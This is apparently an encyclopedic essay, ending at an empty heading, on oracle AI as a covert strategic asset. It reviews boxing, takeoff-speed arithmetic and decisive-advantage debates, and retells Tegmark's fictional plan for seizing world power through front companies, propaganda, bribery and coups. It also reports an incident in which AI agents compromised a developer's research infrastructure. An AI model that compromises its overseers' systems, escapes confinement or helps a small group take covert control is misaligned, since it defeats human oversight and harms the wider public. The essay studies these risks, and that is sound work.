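# Oracle AI as a secret strategic asset for a leading AI project

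## What an oracle AI is and what early writers expected one project to do with it

An oracle AI is an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. The term comes from writing about superintelligence, machine intelligence that far exceeds that of humans in nearly every field. The main early texts appeared before any company sold a general-purpose chatbot. Early writers discussed oracles chiefly as a safety measure, because they thought a machine that could only answer questions would do less harm than one that could act. Some also saw that an oracle would be a very valuable asset to its sole owner. A single company, state programme or research group (the "leading project") could question its oracle in private and act on the answers. It might then gain a permanent lead, or stop rival projects from building something dangerous.

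No single text sets out this whole plan. It is a reconstruction from a mathematician's 1965 remark, a philosophy paper, a book, a chapter on strategy, a few online reference pages and a piece of fiction. Several of the writers described their part of the plan as a danger.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The usual definition of an oracle AI, an AI whose only actions are its answers, goes back to *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012, *Minds and Machines*). The wiki of LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion, credits the name to Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) counts a pocket calculator as an oracle that already outperforms people, but only in a narrow domain. The oracle that mattered for strategy would not be limited in this way. If asked how to double the energy that a battery stores, it would return a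 design, and people would still have to build the battery.

Bostrom set the oracle beside two other "castes" of machine. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one: told to build the battery factory, it builds the factory and stops. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world on its own. Put in charge of a country's energy supply, it would decide for itself whether batteries came into the matter at all. (He discussed a fourth caste, the tool, which is software with no goals of its own, but he doubted that a very capable tool would stay passive.)

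*Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, sorts the castes by how far the machine acts on a set of preferences and by how far people keep a say in what it does. A participant offered Google's search engine as an analogue for the oracle, an industrial robot for the genie, and an automated trading system for the sovereign. These analogues are rough, but they show that a sovereign need not be grand. An AI that did an office job without supervision would count as one.

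The castes are also closer in power than their names suggest. Bostrom argued that each could more or less do the work of the others. An oracle's owners could, for example, ask it how to build a genie. The castes differ in how people try to control them. A project that chooses an oracle gives up speed and convenience, because people must carry out every answer. But it need not give up much of what it could eventually achieve, which is why oracles interest more than just people who study safety.

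A project that wanted a plan for getting ahead of its rivals would need something closer to an unrestricted oracle than the weaker variants Bostrom listed. These include one that handles only mathematics, one that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undecided", and one that refuses to answer when it predicts that the consequences of answering would meet some preset definition of disaster.

### Why an oracle looked like the safest first superintelligence

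Confinement, or boxing, means keeping an AI cut off from the world except for a narrow, approved channel. In a simple case, the AI runs on a computer with no internet connection, and its only output is text that its operators read on a screen.

In Bostrom's comparison, boxing methods apply fully to an oracle, partly to a genie and not at all to a sovereign, whose purpose is to act outside the box. He thought even a confined genie had little advantage over an oracle, because a project that confines a genie tightly might as well deny it the means to act and ask it for blueprints instead.

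An oracle's goal is also simpler than a sovereign's. The builders of a sovereign must give it a sound grasp of what people really want, and they must get this right on the first attempt. An oracle needs to understand much less about human intentions to answer accurately. If the questions are yes-or-no, its builders do not even have to define what makes an answer useful or informative. Bostrom also saw some value in an oracle that its owners do not trust, because some answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, anyone can check the factors of a very large number by multiplying them together.

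Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risks of advanced AI, thought that oracles only seemed simple. His argument, which both *Superintelligence 15* and the LessWrong wiki relay, is roughly that very few of the things a machine could believe are correct. To find the correct ones, it has to decide what to investigate, how to sort the evidence and perhaps how to improve its own program. That is already the pursuit of a goal, and more computing power would nearly always help with it. A machine built only to answer well could therefore acquire resources on a catastrophic scale to improve its answers. Yudkowsky suggested that people overlook this because telling someone the time does not feel like wanting anything. The argument is informal, and its strength depends on whether a system can search hard for an answer without also looking for ways to search better,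 which nobody had settled when these texts appeared.

Bostrom also worried about a failure that could happen even if the oracle had no hidden goals. A user might ask for a plan to reach some outcome, receive one that meets the request in a way nobody intended, and carry it out. The result would be the same as if the machine had acted by itself. *Thinking inside the box* concluded that an oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted one but remains potentially dangerous.

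Even an oracle that works perfectly is dangerous if its operators are corrupt or foolish, because choosing the questions and receiving the answers gives them great power. A sovereign, once running, offers some protection against being hijacked by its operators. For this reason Bostrom declined to call the oracle the safest caste overall, although he thought its safety attractions were obvious.

### Takeoff, decisive advantage and singleton

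The remaining terms concern competition between projects. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence. Bostrom called it fast if it takes hours, days or weeks, and slow if it takes years or decades. The prologue to Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), reprinted in the magazine Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*, opens with a fast takeoff. At nine on a Friday morning, a company's secret team switches on a machine called Prometheus, which is slightly worse than its makers at programming AI systems but vastly faster. By two that afternoon, it has reached its fifth version and far exceeded the team's performance benchmarks.

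Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a superiority, in technology and other respects, large enough to allow complete world domination. His closest historical case is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. He wrote that it may have had such an advantage or been in a position to get one. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the threshold depends on circumstances, since a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

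A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom used the term broadly, to cover a world democracy as well as a tyranny, one dominant AI, or a set of global norms with effective enforcement. In the 1940s some people proposed a United Nations without vetoes that would hold the only nuclear weapons and have the power to prevent any country from making its own. That would have been a singleton, at least with respect to nuclear weapons.

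### The plan in five steps

The plan is for a project to get ahead of its rivals, keep its oracle confined, ask it questions in private, and act on the answers before anyone catches up.

The oldest part of the idea is asking the machine for help. In 1965 the British mathematician Irving Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that people who quote this passage usually drop the proviso and the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends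 on building the machine early. In the proviso, the makers ask their machine a question and rely on its answer, and the opening sentence gives them a reason to hurry. The famous passage does not mention a rival project or secrecy, though.

In chapter 5 of his book, Bostrom asked whether one project could get so far ahead of its rivals that it could dictate the future. He considered it a serious possibility that the leader would use its lead to disable the competing projects and establish a singleton. The first and last steps of the plan come from that chapter, which is about machine superintelligence in general. The confined oracle comes from the 2012 paper and from chapter 10 of the book. A brief entry in chapter 10's comparison of the castes connects the two ideas by describing an oracle as a source of great power that might give its operator a decisive strategic advantage. Much of the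 plan depends on that entry. Bostrom made the same remark about genies and a similar one about sovereigns, so he was not singling out the oracle as a weapon.

Tegmark is the fullest source on the private questioning and on what people might do with the answers. His Omega Team hides its progress from colleagues, families and governments, keeps the main machine off the internet, and comes to regard it as "the perfect oracle". Its advice brings the team money, then new technology, and eventually control of the world. Prometheus, the team's AI, fits the definition loosely, since it also makes films and writes software that the team runs elsewhere inside sealed virtual machines. But everything leaving the main system passes through a computer the team controls, and people decide what to do with it.

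A project might act against its rivals for safety rather than ambition. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, supposed that every AI project carries some risk of destroying humanity. If each project carries a risk *p*, and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* projects is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an illustrative risk of 5 per cent, humanity would have about a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty projects. One project's care does not change this if others keep starting, so something has to end the period of risk. Dewey found four kinds of strategy that could plausibly do so: international coordination, a sovereign AI, a project empowered by AI, and some other decisive technological advantage. A privately held oracle would fit most naturally under the third.

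Arbital, an online reference work on making advanced AI safe, calls the action that would end the period a "pivotal act". Its page *Pivotal act* uses the term for actions that make a large positive difference to the very long-term future, such as preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences.

| Source | Part of the plan | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | Makers ask the machine for guidance | Hopeful, if the machine is docile |
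| Armstrong and colleagues (2012) | The confined oracle | Cautious; possibly safer, still dangerous |
| Bostrom (2014) | The lead and its use against rivals; the oracle as a source of power | Mostly a warning |
| Dewey (2015) | A reason to end the danger from further projects | A survey of strategies |
| Tegmark (2017) | Private questions turned into power | Fiction, told to provoke debate |
| Arbital (usage note from 2021) | The act that ends the danger | In favour of seeking such acts, mainly with a limited task AI |

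### How far the writers meant it

Reading the table as the agenda of a school of thought would overstate the case. Armstrong and his co-authors were asking how to control an oracle, and they treated the people around it as one of the weak points. Bostrom wrote about an oracle's power while discussing what could go wrong. Tegmark ended his story by asking readers whether they would want anything like it to happen. Impett's *Prometheus Wired*, a review of the book, reports that Tegmark insists Prometheus would eventually escape control.

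The pivotal-act writers wanted someone to carry out such an act, but they mostly had in mind an AI other than an oracle. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that follows a series of human orders, each limited in scope, and equates it with Bostrom's genie. It can consult its users before and during a task, and it needs only as much power as the task demands. Yudkowsky preferred it to a sovereign, though the entry suggests that the change might only bring the problem down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The entry lists oracles as one of three subtypes of task AI, so the oracle plan can draw on the argument for pivotal acts, but applying that argument to oracles needs its own defence. The entry also warns of a continuing moral hazard, because the users who give the orders face temptation for as long as the AI is in use.

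The six texts are also not independent, and their agreement largely reflects the fact that their writers had read one another. Bostrom wrote or co-wrote two of them. Three Oxford researchers wrote the 2012 paper, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, announced Dewey's chapter on its website in December 2015. Tegmark built his story on Good's argument and quoted it in full.

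Early on, *Superintelligence 15* raised the possibility that human oversight would slow a machine so much that well-supervised AIs could not compete with more autonomous ones. An oracle is an extreme case, because its answers have no effect until a person reads them and acts on them. A project that chose an oracle for safety would be competing with the slowest type of AI, and would need a lead long enough to make up for the delay.

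## How long a lead lasts and when it becomes decisive

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a project's chance of pulling away from its rivals depends mostly on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff is fast, the first project will almost certainly finish its takeoff before any other begins. If it is slow, several projects can go through it at the same time, perhaps without any getting far ahead. A takeoff of medium speed, lasting months or a few years, could lead to either outcome.

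Even when takeoffs overlap, the projects can end up far apart in capability. Bostrom therefore focused on whether any rival would emerge close enough behind the leader to deny it a decisive strategic advantage. To find out, he looked at the history of earlier races and then at a worked example.

### Gaps in earlier technology races

Bostrom estimated how far the United States and the Soviet Union were apart in six technologies that both countries considered strategically important.

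| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
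| Multiple-warhead missile | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

He concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. The figures are rough, and some depend on definitions. He dated the Soviet fusion bomb to a 1955 test in which fusion supplied most of the power. Counting a 1953 test that involved some fusion would have cut the gap to about nine months. The sample is also small, with only six races, all between the same two superpowers.

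Bostrom thought that mathematical discoveries might resemble AI more closely, because nobody has to build a factory to use them. British government cryptographers knew two central ideas in public-key cryptography by the early 1970s, and academics discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978. A small group can evidently keep an important idea secret for several years.

A long lead in one technology may still not be decisive. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a forum post, tentatively treats a four-year lead in nuclear weapons as enough for a decisive strategic advantage. The United States had such a lead but did not use it to dominate the Soviet Union. Commenters on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), the reading group's notes on Bostrom's chapter, debated whether it could have. One thought that a ruthless United States could have bombed Soviet cities and replenished its stock of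 bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its army, territory and manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. KatjaGrace added that even if the country could have dominated the world this way, a small group within it would have found it hard to do the same. This matters for a private AI project, which starts out much smaller than a state.

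A leader today would also face rivals with nuclear weapons. The guests on a podcast episode presented by Luisa Rodriguez doubted that even a large lead in AI would overcome a nuclear deterrent. A country cannot rehearse a first strike or a malware attack on the real target, so it can hardly be confident of success. The guests thought the most plausible way to defeat a deterrent was a cyberattack on the networks linking a country's leaders to its weapons. Even a strike that was 95 per cent effective would leave the attacker exposed to the surviving weapons.

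### A six-month lead and a two-week lead

In Bostrom's worked example, the takeoff lasts one year and the leading project starts six months before its nearest rival. The leader takes nine months to reach the crossover, the point after which an AI contributes more to its own improvement than all human effort does. It takes another three months to reach strong superintelligence, a level vastly beyond the combined intellect of present-day humanity.

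If the leader starts at month 0, it reaches the crossover in month 9 and strong superintelligence in month 12. The follower starts in month 6 and reaches the crossover in month 15. The leader therefore has strong superintelligence three months before its rival starts to improve itself rapidly. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and a chance to disable the competing projects.

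The example generalises easily. Let *L* be the lead, *C* the time from the start of takeoff to the crossover, and *S* the time from the crossover to strong superintelligence. The leader finishes at *C* + *S*, and the follower reaches the crossover at *L* + *C*. The difference is

margin = (*L* + *C*) − (*C* + *S*) = *L* − *S*.

Whether the projects take nine months or nine years to reach the crossover doesn't affect the margin, provided both take equally long. In Bostrom's example, the lead is six months and the leader needs three months to get from the crossover to strong superintelligence, so the margin is 6 − 3 = 3 months.

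Rival companies now sometimes release comparable models within weeks of each other. With a two-week lead and everything else unchanged, the margin falls to about −2.5 months, so the follower passes the crossover two and a half months before the leader finishes. A two-week lead gives a positive margin only if the final stretch takes less than two weeks. The result therefore depends on the assumption that *S* is short compared with the lead. Past races are some guide to *L* but not to *S*, because no technology has yet improved itself in this way.

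The formula also assumes that the follower gets no help from the leader. Diffusion, the spread of a leader's methods by publication, copying, theft or independent discovery, would shorten the follower's climb and reduce the margin by the same amount. Bostrom expected a rival to need many months to switch to a better approach, even if it could watch the leader closely. A commenter on KatjaGrace's notes asked why a rival with access to the leader's code could not simply run it. Another suggested that the rival might be slow to accept that its own approach was losing, or might have different computers. Bostrom conceded in a note that an AI could be especially easy to steal, because someone could copy the software to a memory device and leave with it.

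He also argued that a follower can fall too far behind to copy the leader. He compared this to a cyclist who drops too far back for the riders in front to block the wind. The leader's newest methods might run only on tools that the follower does not yet have.

Having people check and carry out an oracle's answers would also lengthen *S*. If *S* grew from Bostrom's three months to ten, the leader would finish in month 19. A rival that started six months later but let its AI improve itself directly would finish in month 18, so the leader would lose its whole lead by confining its AI. Even if some lead remained, it would have to be long enough for people to act on the oracle's answers against other projects.

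### Why the last stretch might be short

Bostrom expected rapid progress after the crossover because of a feedback loop. He wrote the rate at which a system improves as

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*,

where *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving it, and *R* is "recalcitrance", or how strongly the system resists improvement. The effort comes from the project's staff, the rest of the world and the AI itself. After the crossover the AI supplies most of it, so every gain in intelligence also increases the effort behind the next gain.

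In the simplest case, *R* is a constant *k* and the AI supplies all the effort, so *O* = *I*. Then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, so ability grows exponentially and a fixed lead in time means a fixed ratio in ability. If ability doubles every three months, a leader six months ahead is always four times as capable as its follower, and a leader two weeks ahead is only about 1.1 times as capable.

Bostrom's other illustration is more dramatic. Here the system becomes easier to improve as it gets better, with *R* = 1/*I*, and people contribute a constant effort *c* that doubles the system's ability every 18 months. Once the AI adds its own effort, the equation becomes

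d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*.

The next doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and ability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. At 18 months the equation gives an infinite value. Bostrom noted that growth would run into physical limits before then.

The solution to this equation, with *t* in months after the crossover, is *I*/(*I* + *c*) = ½ × 2^(*t*/18). Applying it to two projects on the same path shows how a constant lead in time turns into a growing lead in ability:

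| Leader's ability, as a multiple of its level at the crossover | Leader's ability divided by follower's, six-month lead | The same, two-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | about 260 | about 19 |

If a thousandfold gain counts as strong superintelligence, *S* is 18 months here, and the margin for a six-month lead is −12 months. When the leader finishes, the follower is about 260 times less capable, even though it passed the crossover a year earlier. A decisive advantage therefore doesn't require a positive margin. But most of the gap opens during the last two and a half months, while the leader goes from ten times its crossover level to a thousand times. If growth levelled off at ten times, a two-week lead would give almost no advantage. If *R* rose in proportion to *I*, ability would grow linearly and the follower's relative disadvantage would shrink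 every month.

Bostrom gave several reasons to expect that AI systems would be easy to improve around human level, which he called low recalcitrance. One was that a machine that could read as well as a ten-year-old, but far faster, might absorb the Library of Congress within weeks. Today's language models have already trained on much of the internet, so they have already had much of that gain. Another was that a project could quickly buy more computers once its system showed promise. He acknowledged that this would be harder if the first human-level system already ran on expensive supercomputers, which was one reason he could not rule out a slow takeoff. Frontier AI now depends on very large, expensive data centres, which is closer to that exception than to his main case.

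### Can one project outgrow the world?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether a small project could get so far ahead. In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's notes, he argued that new technologies usually spread across the world, or at least across a country or a wartime coalition. He also argued that a small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology makes up for the difference in size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, a jump he considered conceivable but unlikely.

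The number comes from the size of the world economy, which produced somewhat less than 100 trillion dollars a year at the time. Multiplying a billion dollars by 10,000 gives 10 trillion, which Christiano described in the comments as only a modest fraction of total output. A 1,000-fold gain would give 1 trillion, less than the world spends on its armed forces. The required gain shrinks as the budget grows, so a project that spent 100 billion dollars a year would need a gain of about 100-fold. Some AI projects now spend on that scale, which makes this part of the objection weaker than it was in 2014.

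The commenter diegocaleiro replied that a project need not match the whole economy. It might only need to overpower a crucial part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or it might steal what it could not produce. Christiano answered that stealing works only for a project better at theft than the rest of the world, and that AI looked more suited to productive work than to war. He thought others were more likely to seize a dominant AI firm's assets than the firm was to seize theirs. He accepted that a sophisticated AI might do well in an all-out conflict against an unprepared world, but said he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared when human-level AI looked close.

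Christiano found another path more realistic. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might hold 90 per cent once everyone had revalued those resources. The change would have to be both abrupt and unexpected. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, so they disagreed mainly about how likely such changes are.

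Another commenter pointed out that Cortés and Pizarro each conquered a large empire with a few hundred men, which gives some support to the view that size is not the only thing that matters. Others objected that the Spaniards had help from disease and from many thousands of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, replied that an AI could have allies too. It might advise one side in a war between human factions and end up in charge after it. The conquests show that a small force can win by exploiting divisions among its opponents, but they are weaker evidence about a research project whose rivals have similar technology and know that it exists.

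In 2018 Christiano made a fuller case for a gradual takeoff. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already have changed the world a great deal. The leader would then be developing the extremely capable AI in an economy full of strong AI, with rivals only a little behind. KatjaGrace had earlier made a similar point about Bostrom's own model. Before the crossover in that model, most of the effort that improves the leading system comes from people, including people outside the project, so the rest of the world is probably improving at a similar speed.

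### Could a project hoard its way to a decisive lead?

In 2019 Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture for the sake of argument and tried to show that one project could win anyway. He assumed the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. His example was the Germany of 1939 fighting the world of 1910. At the faster pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead had been.

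Kokotajlo then explained how a project might build up such a lead. Each project makes discoveries and either publishes them or keeps them private, and everyone can use what others publish. The project with the most private discoveries is therefore ahead of every other, even if the rest of the world makes far more discoveries in total. Suppose the leader makes 12 private discoveries a year, its nearest rival makes 10, and everyone else publishes 100. After three years the leader can use 336 discoveries and the rival 330, though the leader made only about a tenth of the world's new discoveries. But an advantage of 6 in 330 is hardly decisive. For the argument to work, private discoveries must matter much more than public ones, or discoveries must speed up further discovery. Kokotajlo left the second possibility out of his simple version, but he expected it to widen the gap very quickly.

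He gave two reasons why the lead might survive. First, leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, so they would not become 10 to 100 times faster along with research. Even though Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. Second, a project could go for years without selling anything. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent company, was then losing roughly a billion dollars a year.

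Christiano and other commenters argued that a company that sells its technology can spend the proceeds on more research and computers, while one that refuses to sell depends on its investors for money. If AI makes the economy grow very fast, an investor who is rich one year may look poor three years later beside the companies that have been selling in the meantime. Kokotajlo conceded much of this, but suggested that a government could avoid the problem by taxing the boom and using the revenue to fund a secret project. Another participant proposed that a company could sell access to its AI while keeping its methods private, much as Google does with its search engine.

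Grace raised a different problem, which is that the 30-year figure comes from large countries that already hold a sizeable share of the world's resources. A billion-dollar project has roughly one part in 100,000 of those resources and would have to double about seventeen times to match the world. A 30-year lead in technology might get a great power through the last few doublings, but that would not explain how a small company had managed all the earlier ones.

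Kokotajlo put the chance that one project or AI could gain a decisive advantage in such a future at 30 per cent or more. He later decided that the argument contained a big mistake and recommended against including it in a collection of the forum's best posts, although one reviewer thought the core claim survived. At least one point does survive, which is that a lead of a few months is worth more when progress is faster. It is much less clear whether a leader can keep a lead that long while everything around it speeds up.

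### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Developers have begun to measure how much AI contributes to its own improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for each human workday. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's working time. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

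In November a second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, reported that the agents, working unaided, succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Performance varies widely with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

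These figures show rapid progress towards the crossover, but they do not show that OpenAI has reached it. Three agent-workdays for every human workday would meet the definition only if an agent's day contributed about as much as a person's. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities and judged the results.

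Work that agents cannot do also limits the overall gain. If AI makes half of a project's work ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project runs only about 1.8 times as fast. OpenAI expected the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of agent use.

Forecasts based on tests of AI ability have run well ahead of what companies see in their own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with company figures for the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with 80 per cent success. Extrapolations from tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For *AI 2027*, a 2025 AI Futures Project scenario co-written by Kokotajlo, the ratios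 were 111 and 114. Naam also found that the gap had widened between June and October. He had earlier put the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

Such ratios look less extreme when converted into time. If the length of task that agents can complete doubled every four months, a factor of 111 would amount to a delay of a little over two years, or longer if growth were slower. Researchers also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which can hold down the measured success rate. In METR's own November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Naam's comparison is good evidence that test scores don't measure how much research an AI can do, but it is weaker evidence that takeoff will be slow,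 because it covers a period when people still direct the work.

A pause in training can also erase a short lead. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down part of its training system after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. A project with a two-week lead in that work would have lost it if its rivals had carried on.

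Bostrom's result depends on *S*, the time from the crossover to strong superintelligence, but none of these measurements gives its value. The best clue may be computing power. OpenAI already counted it among the limits on research and thought it might matter more as other bottlenecks disappeared. If an AI designing its successor still has to wait for experiments to run on scarce chips, better ideas alone will not reduce *S* to days. A rival with more chips could then make up for a late start.

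## How answers from a confined machine become money, technology and power

An oracle cannot sign a contract, run a factory or stand for election, so a leading project needs people to turn its answers into money, technology and power. How long this takes matters a great deal, because the project's lead may last only weeks or months.

### Instructions in place of actions

Bostrom claims that the castes can do one another's work. A genie behaves like an oracle if its owners only command it to answer questions. An oracle can replace a genie if its owners ask for the easiest way to get a job done and then follow the instructions. If they found this tedious, they could ask the oracle for a genie's source code and run it.

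Restricting the oracle to "yes" and "no" would slow its owners down but would not block this route, since with enough time they could still extract everything. In a note, Bostrom suggested asking the oracle to think of a program for a genie, and then asking whether each binary digit of the program is a zero. A ten-megabyte program has 80 million binary digits, so extracting it would take about two and a half years at one question a second.

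Owners who run a genie from the oracle's code lose the benefit of confinement. Those who keep their machine confined work more slowly, though Bostrom expected the difference to be relatively small. *Superintelligence 15* treats this as less certain. If people only have to check in with a machine once a day, they slow the work very little, but if they have to understand every decision, the work could become very slow. The difference also depends on how much work each answer creates. A single blueprint can keep a thousand builders busy for a year, during which the machine's speed makes no difference.

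An oracle's owners can hire the builders if they have money. Bostrom compared the world economy to a weak genie that charges for its services. A customer can order a pizza from it but not peace, because its many parts serve different masters with competing aims. The owners could pay to have most ordinary instructions carried out, but they would have to persuade or coerce people to get anything those people will not sell.

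*Superintelligence 8*, an earlier set of notes from the same reading group, lists the abilities that Bostrom thought would matter most to an AI seeking control of the world: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and improving its own intelligence. He called an ability a "superpower" only if the AI was substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. An oracle could pass on much of this as text, such as a plan, a design or a speech. Hacking is harder to separate from action, since someone has to run the code on a computer that can reach the target.

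### Asking what would happen and asking how

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong and his co-authors distinguished predictions, which answer "what would happen if", from problems, which ask "how can we achieve this". They thought answers to problems were the greater social danger in the hands of a small group.

An oracle can predict the results of a plan or supply the plan itself. A government that asks what would happen if it raised the tax on fuel already has a policy and learns whether it will work. If a political party asks how it can win the next election with an unpopular leader, it receives a strategy that its own staff might never have thought of. A group that can get such strategies no longer needs much expertise of its own, so a handful of people can attempt what would normally take a large organisation, with fewer colleagues who might object. A strategy for getting one's way is also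 most valuable when opponents do not have it, whereas many predictions, such as flood warnings, are useful to everyone.

The distinction is hard to enforce, because people can solve a problem by asking for enough predictions. A plan with ten yes-or-no choices has 1,024 versions. A group could ask what would happen under each one and carry out the version with the best result. The group would still have to think of the ten choices, so a predictions-only rule would give some protection against people with no ideas, but much less against people who already have a rough plan.

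### Money from a machine with no internet connection

Tegmark's story of the Omega Team shows step by step how a small group might turn a confined machine's answers into power. Its figures are invented, so they are not evidence about real markets, but Tegmark takes the confinement seriously, and it makes the team's work harder at almost every stage.

In the excerpt printed in Nautilus, Prometheus learns from a stored copy of much of the web. The team first earns money on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people did small paid tasks such as transcribing audio and classifying images. By the first evening, Prometheus can do about half of the types of task on the site acceptably. It writes a small program for each type, and the team runs these programs on computers rented from Amazon. Each dollar of rent brings in more than two dollars in fees. Customers pay after about eight hours and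 the team spends the proceeds on more computers, so its money doubles three times a day.

The doubling cannot continue for long, because the team begins to use up the site's supply of tasks and finds it cannot earn more than about $1 million a day without attracting attention. Another week of doubling would multiply its money about two million times, which no website of this kind could absorb. Concealment also takes months of preparation, because the team has to open thousands of accounts under invented names before it switches Prometheus on.

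The team confines the small programs too, because it cannot fully understand what they might do. Each one runs inside a simulated computer called Pandora's Box. For transcription, one audio file goes in and one text document comes out. The system then wipes the program's memory and reinstalls the program from scratch, so it can never learn from its work.

The team wants to sell computer games next. It expects Prometheus to develop one in a day, using $1 million of rented computing, and thinks the game might bring in $250 million in a week. But a game needs full access to the player's computer, so the team could not confine the code, and a skilled player might take it apart. The team's cybersecurity specialist talks the others out of it. For the same reason, they stay out of the rest of the software market, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They also consider the stock market, but new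 regulations limit their options and they expect to make more from their own products.

The team settles on films, which are valuable, purely digital and safe to play. It starts with animation to avoid questions about who the actors are. Computing for the first film costs most of a day's income. People must still buy the advertising and recruit staff, since the team does not trust Prometheus with either. A front company sells most episodes for 49 cents each and claims to buy them from independent producers in places such as Yakutsk, where few journalists will go to check. It later hires real screenwriters, who know nothing about Prometheus, to make the claim more believable.

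The film business earns 10 million dollars a day within a month and more than 100 million within three. At 49 cents an episode, 100 million dollars a day means about 200 million paid episodes. By then the number of viewers limits income much more than Prometheus's production speed does. The figures also give a rough idea of how much income the team loses by keeping Prometheus confined. The team had expected a single game to average about 36 million dollars a day in its first week, more than three times the film business's daily income after a month.

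### From research reports to a world government

The team now pays engineers around the world to build data centres from Prometheus's blueprints, using only standard parts to save time. Front companies own the buildings, and the staff believe they are running an ordinary cloud-computing business.

Better computer chips require new science. Robotic factories that Prometheus could control directly might have been the fastest method, but the team refuses to build them because it fears that Prometheus would escape. Instead, it hires scientists and engineers at several sites and gives them research reports written by Prometheus, telling each site that the reports come from colleagues elsewhere. Prometheus predicts how long people will need to understand and build each device, and uses these predictions to plan the quickest route. Even so, the team needs two years to produce much better hardware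 than anyone else has. It gives up the money it could have made from selling the hardware, so as not to help competitors, and uses the hardware only to upgrade Prometheus.

Other front companies sell inventions, including a battery that stores twice as much energy in half the mass. Two of the new drugs have reached only Phase II trials, which are usually the first to test whether a treatment works in patients. Tegmark lets Prometheus shorten the research but not skip the trials.

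Political power takes longer still. Within a year of the launch, the media company adds free news channels that it deliberately runs at a loss. They build trust until about two years after the launch, then begin trying to change people's minds. Prometheus advises on which politicians to present favourably, which to expose and whom to bribe. Parties that support the team's programme, which includes tax cuts, open borders and lower military spending, win elections in one country after another. An alliance backed by the team's companies gradually takes over the work of national governments, and coups or uprisings remove the few dictators who refuse to be bought. The story gives no date for this last stage.

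The team hires people, sells them things and persuades them, so it doesn't need a superweapon. In Bostrom's terms, it buys whatever the economy can deliver and uses the news channels for the rest. The plan therefore depends on millions of people responding roughly as Prometheus expects, and the team's success in the story shows only that Tegmark could imagine such responses.

### How the story's assumptions have aged

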